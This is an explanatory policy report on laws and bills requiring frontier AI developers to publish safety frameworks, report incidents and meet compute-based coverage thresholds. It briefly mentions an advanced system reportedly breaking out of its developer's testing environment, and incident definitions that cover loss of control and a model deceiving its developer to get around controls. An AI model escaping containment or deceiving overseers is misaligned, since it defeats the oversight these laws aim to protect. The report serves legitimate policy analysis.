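# Designing mandatory safety and transparency standards for AI developers

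## What a mandatory standard is, and which ones exist

Mandatory safety and transparency standards for AI developers are legal requirements on the companies that build the most capable AI models. They require a company to take steps before and after it releases a model, such as testing it for dangerous abilities, publishing its procedures for controlling risk, and telling a government office when something goes badly wrong. The European Union adopted the first large law of this kind in 2024, and South Korea and several US states followed. As of December 2026, members of the US Congress have proposed three competing federal bills, but none has passed, so the federal government relies on a voluntary agreement with the companies.

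### Law, promise and voluntary standard

A standard is mandatory when a legislature, or an agency acting with its authority, imposes it on a defined group and a public body can act against members who ignore it. Virginia's recent law about outside organisations that verify AI safety does not meet that test because, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out, it imposes no requirements and only instructs state officials.

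Voluntary promises by companies are older than mandatory standards. From 2023 onwards, several leading developers published safety frameworks, written procedures for assessing and reducing the worst risks from their models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. These promises have some legal weight, since US consumer protection law forbids deceptive statements to the public. But a company can rewrite or withdraw its framework whenever it likes, and no authority can object that the framework was too weak.

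Outside bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary technical standards through committees and consultation. Companies adopt them to reassure customers or to work in a common way. Lawmakers often give these standards legal force later, either by requiring companies to follow them or by treating companies that follow them as having met a legal duty. Much of the EU's product law takes the second approach.

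Most US state law on the subject takes a hybrid form, in which the legislature requires the company to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The duty to follow the framework is law, but the company chooses most of the content. Whether this is enough is probably the central disagreement in the debate. In an open letter to the Senate in September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations in asking for standards set by "the government, not AI companies". The signatories also asked for mandatory independent audits and argued that greater openness would keep falling short without binding rules.

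### Basic terms

An AI model consists largely of numbers called *weights*, which a computer adjusts during training until the model does its task well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model and can often remove its safeguards, so lawmakers treat theft of weights as a serious event in itself.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Legislators favor this measure because a developer can estimate it in advance, before anyone has tested what the model can do. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model whose training compute exceeds a legal threshold, often 10^26 operations, and a *frontier developer* is a company that has trained or begun training one. Most laws impose their heavier duties only on frontier developers that also have large revenue or spending.

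*Deployment* means making a model available to people outside the company, through an app, a paid connection for other firms' software, or the release of its weights. *Internal use* is the developer's own use of the model, such as to write code or do AI research, and it can begin well before release. A law that applies only at deployment does not cover this period. This gap matters in practice. The ARI letter complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

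A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm above a threshold set by law. California sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A *safety framework* covers how a company handles such risks across all its models, while a *transparency report*, also called a model card or system card, covers one model when the company releases or substantially changes it.

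A *critical safety incident* is an event that the developer must report to government. In the first version of the federal FRONTIER Act, for example, the term covers unauthorised access to model weights, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary by the bill's co-author. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An *independent verifier* is an outside organisation that checks a developer's safety practices. Some of the federal bills would have the government license these organisations.

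### The reason for regulating, and the evidence dilemma

The basic case for regulation is that a developer does not bear all the harm its mistakes cause. If a model breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the loss, while the developer keeps whatever it saved by testing less. Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a release for extra checks may lose customers to one that does not. Outsiders cannot easily judge the danger, since the companies hold most of the relevant knowledge.

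Until 2026, this case rested mostly on forecasts. When Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July of that year, Erin Houchin, one of its Republican sponsors, pointed to an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The best-known incident is a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which led to a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI. According to a New York Times report relayed in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months earlier and the company ignored them. If the report is accurate, the incident is a very direct illustration of the argument, though a single company's lapse does not settle which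 rules would have prevented it.

A government that knows it needs some rule must still decide which one to adopt and when. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes this difficulty as an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may lock in ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm.

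In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that combined safety duties with liability for developers and identified the models it covered largely by training compute. Critics argued that a compute threshold could become obsolete if there was no way to add other measures (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It might eventually cover routine work and miss smaller models that reached worrying abilities through more efficient training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked a group of academics for advice.

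The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, on the ground that they have most of the technical expertise, and requires them to disclose what they do and the evidence for it. Public bodies then check those claims. The rules are meant to produce the information that a later, better-aimed law would need. This addresses a weakness in the simple argument for waiting, since waiting does not generate much evidence by itself. A regulator with no right to incident reports may know little more in three years than it does today.

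How far the approach resolves the dilemma depends on verification, which is the less developed half of California's resulting statute. The statute provides for incident reports and whistleblower protection but does not require outside audits, so the state still learns about a developer's safety work largely from the developer. Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors do not present the approach as a finished solution. In the Ziosi paper, they write that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

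The two errors also differ in how easily a government can undo them. A legislature can amend a clumsy reporting rule, at some cost to the firms that already comply with it, but it cannot reverse fifty deaths. This difference favours acting early with rules that are easy to revise. It is a weaker argument for detailed technical requirements, which take longer to write and change. SB 53, the California statute, makes modest provision for revision by requiring a state department to review the law's key definitions each year from 2027 and recommend updates.

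### Laws now on the books

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the law that most directly binds US developers today. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier developers of any size must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls the state a test bed and stresses that legislators chose to require disclosure rather than directly control models or limit what they can do.

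New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's text. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 companies are preparing for it but do not yet have to comply. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* notes that California and New York were the first two states to impose transparency requirements on frontier developers, when most state AI bills dealt with one or two specific harms.

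Illinois legislators then passed S.B. 315. In June 2026 DLA Piper expected Governor JB Pritzker to sign it soon, and by November Ziosi counted Illinois, with New York, among the states whose frameworks SB 53 had inspired. The Illinois law goes further than the others by requiring third-party audits. The pattern may spread. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus around publishing and implementing safety frameworks. That consensus covers the form of the law but leaves open how good a framework has to be.

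The EU's AI Act is broader and covers many uses of AI, but one chapter deals with general-purpose models. All providers of these models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, but it did not propose changing these dates.

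The Act's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary but has legal consequences. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of models above a compute threshold to identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and to maintain a system for managing those risks. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, so enforcement is largely untested.

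Elsewhere, the rules are looser or aimed at different risks. China requires providers of public generative AI services to register them and pass security assessments, with much of the emphasis on content. The United Kingdom has relied on existing regulators and on developers' voluntary testing with its AI Security Institute. Japan's 2025 AI law calls for companies to cooperate with government policy but carries no penalties. Australia's government decided in December 2025 to rely on existing law and set aside an earlier plan for mandatory AI guardrails.

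### The federal position in the United States

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies agreed to run strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press). The accord allows for these steps to become law "over time".

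Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found that the White House had announced no way of enforcing it. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He argued against outside control because the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into, and because law enforcement can pursue misuse when it occurs. The first point is somewhat persuasive as an objection to badly informed rules, but it fits oddly with an accord that depends on outside auditors.

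The accord has since become slightly stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline makes evasion easier to see, but the accord is still not a mandatory standard, and a later administration could drop it without asking Congress.

The bills in Congress began with a draft of the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft borrowed heavily from the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would displace state law for three years and that a safety group complained it did too little about advanced AI. The part on frontier AI became the FRONTIER Act, which the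 two introduced on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. The bill proposed a single national standard in place of differing state rules.

Trahan has since put forward a revised FRONTIER Act. Obernolte has not formally signed on to it, though Trahan says the two are still talking. The new version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It is the least prescriptive of the three current bills because it relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal standards for how safe a model must be.

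The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act comes from Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as a federal floor that states may exceed. About two weeks later they released a discussion draft for comment, which they have not yet introduced as a bill. The draft would require models to meet government-set standards and would place government evaluators inside the companies. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three but object that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

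Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, so a voluntary system and a licence may differ less in practice than they appear to.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure; company-written framework |
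| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect January 2027 | Disclosure; company-written framework |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Passed by June 2026 | Disclosure plus third-party audits |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Statutory duties with a voluntary code |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026; grace period on fines | Statutory risk-management duties |
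| FRONTIER Act (revised) | House proposal; not passed | Independent verification |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft; not introduced | Government-set standards and testing |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate; not passed | Licensing |

None of the three is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, a Republican, had been negotiating a separate safety bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz said that they had no agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Trump opposed federal legislation when the companies signed the accord. Any bill that the current Congress has not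 passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will most likely have to start again in a Congress under Democratic control.

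## Choosing which developers and models are covered

Drafters have to decide which models and companies a law covers, because most AI models pose no catastrophic risk and a small firm may not be able to afford an annual audit. US laws mostly use training compute to select the models and financial thresholds to select the companies that owe the heavier duties.

### The available tests

The usual test for whether a model is covered is how much compute was used to train it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the standard case for this test in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training compute correlates with capability, that outsiders can verify it to some extent, and that a developer cannot easily reduce it without building a worse model. But they recommended it only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination, and advised against using it alone to determine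 which precautions a developer must take. Much of the later criticism applies to laws that adopted the filter without requiring the closer examination.

Revenue shows whether a company can afford compliance, and accountants already audit it. But a revenue threshold misses a laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing. A threshold based on development spending covers that laboratory, though the figure is often private and depends on what counts as AI spending. The number of users shows how many people a faulty product could reach. The EU AI Act includes it among its criteria and presumes high market impact at 10,000 registered business users. User counts are a weak guide to catastrophic risk, because one user seeking a weapon may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a model used only inside the company has no outside users.

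Measured capability is the criterion closest to what legislators worry about. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act covers models, and systems combining several models, based on what they can do, with no fixed compute threshold. But capability can be tested only once there is a model, and the developer needs to protect the weights earlier, during training. Scores also vary with the testers' tools and effort, and a developer that tests its own model has a reason not to try very hard.

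An agency can also designate individual models for coverage. The European Commission may designate a model below the EU's compute threshold as having systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. Designation works well for unusual cases, provided the agency knows the model exists.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the academic study that preceded SB 53, favoured using a mixture of factors to decide which models are covered. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, lists these as a model's capabilities, the access it gives, where companies deploy it and how it behaves under adversarial testing. In its example, a small model that helps design malware would attract scrutiny, while a larger one that only does business analytics might not. This approach is fairer than a single numerical threshold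 but harder to apply, since a company cannot tell from the statute alone whether it is covered. The analytics model may also become harmful if someone steals its weights and puts them to another use.

### The figures in law

| Law or bill | Which models | Which companies owe heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
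| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Above 10^26 | "Large" developers, by revenue |
| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25; designation below it | No company test |
| FRONTIER Act (July), "large" | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act (July), "very large" | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months |

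The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the state laws share the 10^26-operation training compute threshold and apply a revenue test only to "large" developers. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) records that Illinois enacted its version in mid-2026. In California, the bill's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

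The federal figures come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July. That was still the latest version on LegiScan's *US HB9925* page in September. Trahan's later revision is a separate text and may not keep these numbers. Under the July bill, every frontier developer must file transparency and incident reports, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that each higher tier also carries the duties of the tiers below. A July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, puts the top tier at roughly five companies.

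The California and federal tests are hard to rank by strictness because each counts some frontier developers as "large" that the other does not. A developer with $100 million in revenue over three years and $2 billion in AI spending is "large" under the FRONTIER Act but not in California. One with revenue of $600 million a year and $300 million of AI spending over three years is "large" only in California.

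The EU's threshold of 10^25 is a tenth of the American one. A provider whose model crosses it must notify the Commission and may then argue that this particular model does not pose systemic risk, which the American thresholds do not allow.

### Counting the operations

For ordinary language models, engineers estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A parameter is, roughly, one of the model's weights, and a token is a piece of text about the size of a short word. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, so the estimate counts only these *active* parameters.

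A model with 200 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens therefore uses:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is above the EU line and a little over a third of the way to the American one. Suppose the developer then spends another 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. The total rises to 1.06 × 10^26, which crosses the American line. Carnegie Endowment notes that SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, and the July federal text does too. Coverage can therefore begin long after the main training run ends, even after release if the developer keeps training. A careful company would have to keep a running total.

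In the same example, whether the total exceeds the threshold depends on the counting rule. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates its attempts, using about two operations per parameter for each token, and then learns from them, using about six. If it learns from everything it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the 7 × 10^25 operations. Excluding that quarter lowers the total to 8.85 × 10^25, below the threshold. The July text counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes both steps, but does not say so explicitly. The EU Act's recitals expressly count the generation of synthetic training data, and an American drafter could settle the point in a sentence.

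A company doesn't have to be enormous to reach 10^26 operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 69 million hours. The computing would cost about $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, before salaries and failed experiments. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, paired the 10^26 line with a training cost of over $100 million, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The FRONTIER Act's spending condition for "large" developers is several times higher, so a company could train a frontier model and remain in the bottom tier.

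### Whether compute still tracks capability

In 2025, the American threshold was close to the level of the most advanced models. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* plots leading models from 2020 to 2025 against it, using data from the research group Epoch AI. Carnegie reported in October 2025 that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the threshold.

As algorithms improve, developers can build more capable models without reaching a fixed compute threshold. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months, so developers need half as much compute for the same result. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.5 × 10^25 in two years and 10^25 in about four and a half. The rate is only a rough guide. If efficiency doubled every eight months instead,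 the tenfold fall would take a little over two years.

Whether efficiency gains matter depends on what the threshold is for. If the aim is to cover whichever models are most capable at the time, the gains do limited harm as long as the leading companies also keep using more compute. The threshold's main error will then be to cover models that have become ordinary. If the aim is to cover every model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the threshold will miss more of them each year. American laws define catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, not by a model's rank among its rivals, so missing dangerous models is the more serious failure.

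Compute thresholds can miss models for reasons other than training efficiency. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) commented on the California study in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, on the website of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). They argued that different policies need different inclusion criteria, and they expected compute thresholds to become inaccurate by default, covering too many models, too few, or possibly both. They pointed to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and to inference scaling, in which a model does better because it uses more compute on each answer. The training total does not include that extra compute.

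Distillation is probably the easier gap to close through drafting. Training a student model with 20 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly 1% of the American threshold, although its teacher may be far above it. The July federal text adds up the work a developer does on a "preceding" model, but a newly trained student is arguably not a modification of its teacher. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

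To address the remaining gaps, Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, proposes also covering any model that scores high enough on any one of several demanding benchmarks, which the Commerce Department would choose and update. This would cover both efficient and distilled models, but the law would also have to require developers to run the tests, because a developer below the compute threshold would otherwise have no obligation to find out whether its model qualified. One workable arrangement would require testing above a lower compute threshold, perhaps the EU's, and apply the full set of duties only to models that either exceed 10^26 or score high enough on the tests. This is close to what Heim and Koessler had in mind, though it would still miss a distilled model as small as the one described above unless the law addressed distillation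 separately.

### Companies that fall between the tiers

The June draft of the Great American AI Act applied only to developers with at least $50 million in revenue. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was valued at $32 billion but could have fallen below the revenue floor. The July bill removed the floor from the bottom tier and added the spending tests, and the post treats the problem as fixed.

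This problem is only partly fixed. King points out that the top tier requires both high revenue and high spending, so a research company with nothing to sell could spend well over $10 billion and stay out of it. The "large" tier also requires both, so a company with no revenue would be in the bottom tier however much it spent, and would not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. The transparency report is required only when a model is deployed, so a company that never released its model would have to give the government incident reports and little else.

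King proposes letting either revenue or spending trigger the top tier. This would bring in the research company, but it would create a smaller problem. A large retailer that trained a single model just over the compute line, for perhaps $140 million, would also join the top tier because of its grocery sales. Relying on spending alone would bring in the research company without the retailer.

A developer might also try to avoid coverage by splitting itself into one company that trains models and another that sells them. To prevent this, the bill combines the revenue and spending of affiliates, and it counts spending regardless of how accountants classify it. But its definition of an affiliate refers only to control "through an intermediary" and omits direct control, which the usual corporate definition includes. A court might well read the definition more broadly, but drafters should not rely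 on that. An investor that pays for training without controlling the developer falls outside the definition on any reading.

A frontier developer is a company that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so a company that buys the weights and does no training of its own may not qualify. The drafters did anticipate such sales, since a large developer must renew its registration when a model changes owners. The 36-month window also moves forward every month, so a company that stops spending can drop out of a tier while customers are still using its model. Attaching the duties to the model for as long as anyone operates it, and passing them to whoever acquires it, would address both cases.

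### Internal, open-weight and foreign models

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a model includes models that a company uses only internally, and the bill covers a developer once it begins training. The developer's duties depend on its size. Large developers must send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the verifiers of very large developers must also examine internal use. Bottom-tier developers have no equivalent duty, but their incident reports must state whether internal use was involved. Most duties in the EU Act apply when a developer places a model on the market. A recital excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, which could exclude a model that a company uses only for its own research.

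The July bill's compute threshold and definition of deployment do not exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Releasing a model's weights counts as a substantial modification, so a company that had offered the model only through its own servers would have to publish a new transparency report. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a Senate bill that also uses a 10^26 compute threshold, expressly counts open-source release as deployment, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

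It is harder to decide how the rules should apply to someone who modifies another company's open model. The July text adds the compute used for later fine-tuning to that of the original training run, but it is unclear whether a small firm that fine-tunes a 10^26-operation model over a weekend has then trained a frontier model or only the small addition. European Commission guidelines avoid this ambiguity by treating a modifier as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, that means more than 4 × 10^25. The rule protects small firms and hobbyists, but the compute used for a modification is a poor measure of its danger, because removing a model's safeguards can take very little compute.

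The laws cover foreign developers but can be hard to enforce against them. The FRONTIER Act covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and the EU Act applies to providers that sell into the EU from anywhere. A foreign company with American customers has revenue to lose, but one that posts weights on a website abroad may have no assets that a US court can seize, and nobody can easily check its compute figures. Some important foreign models would also fall below the compute thresholds. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported training its 2024 V3 model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is a third of the EU threshold and about 3% of the American one. To address such models, a legislature would probably have to place duties on the domestic companies that host them or build them into products, because tests based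 on who trained a model do not cover those companies.

### Raising and lowering the thresholds

All these numbers will need revision. Under the July bill, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them, and must consider at least every two years whether an increase is warranted. Any change takes effect at least 180 days after publication.

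The restriction conflicts with the bill's instructions. The Under Secretary must set each threshold where it best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold. Reason estimates that the same capability would need almost two thirds less compute by the first two-yearly review, but the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold in response without a new act of Congress.

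The restriction is defensible because it assures small companies that no official can extend the law to them and leaves the decision about whom to regulate to elected members. It is fairly sensible for the dollar thresholds, since inflation gradually pushes more firms over a fixed sum. Compute has no equivalent of inflation, and even the bill's supporters object to treating it the same way. King asks Congress to let the Under Secretary move the compute threshold in either direction, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* also calls for a power to lower it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another commentary on the bill, notes the same limit. The Center for Data Innovation had urged a "dynamic compute-threshold mechanism" for the June draft, according to ITIF's *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

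California's experience suggests why such powers are rare. In April 2025 Arnold and Bernardo warned that mechanisms for updating the rules would probably be left out unless someone championed them. The committee's analysis shows that by September legislators had removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers SB 53 covers. That left only the state department's yearly recommendations, and Reason doubts whether the department can persuade the legislature to act on them. The EU, by contrast, gave the European Commission power to amend its threshold as technology changes.

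LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a middle course in which Congress can put a general definition in the statute and let an agency issue and update a more detailed one within it. Here, Congress could set a floor, say 10^25 operations, and let the agency raise or lower the working threshold, but never below that floor, with published reasons and the 180 days' notice already in the bill. Small developers would still have a firm guarantee that models below the floor are exempt, and the agency could lower the working threshold if a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations proved as dangerous as those Congress had in mind.

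## Writing the safety duties: company plans or government requirements

A law can require the companies it covers to take a particular action, reach a particular result, or write and follow a safety plan. American law on frontier AI has mostly relied on plans. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the California, New York and Illinois statutes, lists safety frameworks among their main elements. The SAFE AI Act would add standards written by the government.

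### Three forms of duty

*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer, gives the usual account of these choices. It divides a firm's work into planning, acting and producing an output, and explains that a government can intervene at any of these stages. A *prescriptive* rule, which the paper calls technology-based, names the equipment or method the firm must use. A *performance-based* rule limits the output, such as the amount of a pollutant, and leaves the method to the firm. A *management-based* rule governs planning by requiring the firm to study its own hazards, write procedures to control them and follow those procedures. American meat and poultry plants have worked under such a rule since the late 1990s. Each plant identifies the steps at which contamination can enter, sets limits for those steps and monitors them.

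Coglianese and Lazer argued that prescriptive rules suit industries whose firms resemble one another, and that performance-based rules suit hazards a regulator can measure. They recommended management-based rules where neither condition holds. Frontier AI only partly fits the case for management-based rules. Regulators cannot measure a catastrophe that has not happened, but the leading developers are few, they train similar models on similar hardware, and thieves would probably attack them in similar ways. For some duties, a common rule is therefore more practical than it would be for thousands of food plants.

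Some evidence suggests that requiring firms to plan changes what they do. Fourteen US states adopted management-based pollution laws in the 1990s. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear used data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants and found that those required to plan cut their toxic releases by more than those that were not. The result is encouraging but transfers poorly to AI. The plants already reported the weight of their releases every year, so anyone could see whether a plan was working, whereas there is no comparable measure for a framework on catastrophic risk.

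### One duty written three ways

A government could write the duty to protect model weights from theft as a prescriptive rule: *A developer shall encrypt stored weights, require two authorised employees to approve any copy, and limit outgoing data from the servers that hold the weights to one megabyte per second.* The data limit slows theft, which gives security staff time to notice. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, so a thief would need 10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 10^6 seconds, or more than eleven days, to send it out. In May 2025, Anthropic described two-person approval and controls on outgoing data among its own protections.

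An inspector can check each of these conditions quickly. But the limit would not stop a thief from carrying out a disk, and a compressed copy would take less time to transfer. A limit that suits a research cluster could also be too low for a cluster that serves customers.

A performance-based version might read: *A developer shall ensure that ten experienced attackers, with $1 million and several months, cannot copy the weights.* The figures follow an attacker profile in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues that grades defences by the strength of the attacker they can stop. This wording lets the company choose the cheapest effective method. Compliance is much harder to check, because an absence of thefts proves little. A company with a 5% chance of losing its weights each year still has a 77% chance (0.95^5) of going five years without a theft. To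 test the defences, the regulator would have to hire such a team to attack them, which is expensive and covers only the attacks the team thinks of.

A management-based version might read: *A developer shall identify who might steal its weights, choose suitable protections, publish and follow its procedures, and review them every year.* This wording is easy to write and allows for differences between companies. It also lets a company decide that it lacks the means to stop a foreign intelligence service and plan only for ordinary criminals, and the company complies as long as it publishes that decision and follows the resulting plan.

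Governments often combine company plans with requirements of their own. The US Department of Agriculture required meat plants to write safety plans and also set a limit on salmonella. It treated repeated failures to meet the limit as grounds for withdrawing its inspectors, without whom a plant cannot sell meat. In *Supreme Beef v. USDA* (2001), a federal appeals court held that the department's statute did not authorise this use of the limit. A legislature that wants an agency to set results as well as require plans should therefore give it that power expressly.

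### The framework duty in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, takes the management-based form. Section 4 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework that applies to all its frontier models. The framework is due a year after enactment or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. It must include "information relating to how" the company handles each of nine subjects. Most of the duty therefore consists of explaining the company's practices and following them as explained.

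The company must identify the risk thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and explain how it assesses each model against them. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 framework places a model at its "High" level for biology if the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The bill lets the company decide how high to set the thresholds and which tests to use, but requires it to explain how it uses a third party to assess the risk that a model will exceed the thresholds and to judge how well the safeguards work.

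The July list has no separate item for mitigation, meaning the safeguards a company applies to a dangerous model, although two other items refer to "such mitigation" as if an earlier one had introduced it. The omission is probably a drafting error, because California's SB 53 includes the item and the rest of the federal list follows SB 53 closely. The federal bill's definition of a framework includes protocols to "mitigate" catastrophic risks, and a court might rely on that definition to fill the gap. But unless the missing item is added, a company could argue that it need only explain how it reviews its safeguards, not what they are.

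The framework must also explain how the company reviews its results when it decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. This requirement is slightly broader than the one in SB 53, which refers to *extensive* internal use. Neither text forbids release when the results are bad, so a company has to stop only if it has promised to in its own framework.

On weight security, the bill requires the company to explain how it protects nonpublic weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. California's version adds that the threat may come from internal or external parties, which makes clear that the company must plan for threats from its own employees. The remaining items cover the company's response to critical safety incidents, its internal governance, its use of widely accepted outside practices, and what will prompt it to revise the framework. The governance item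 does not make any named person responsible for the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation, would require each developer to name an officer.

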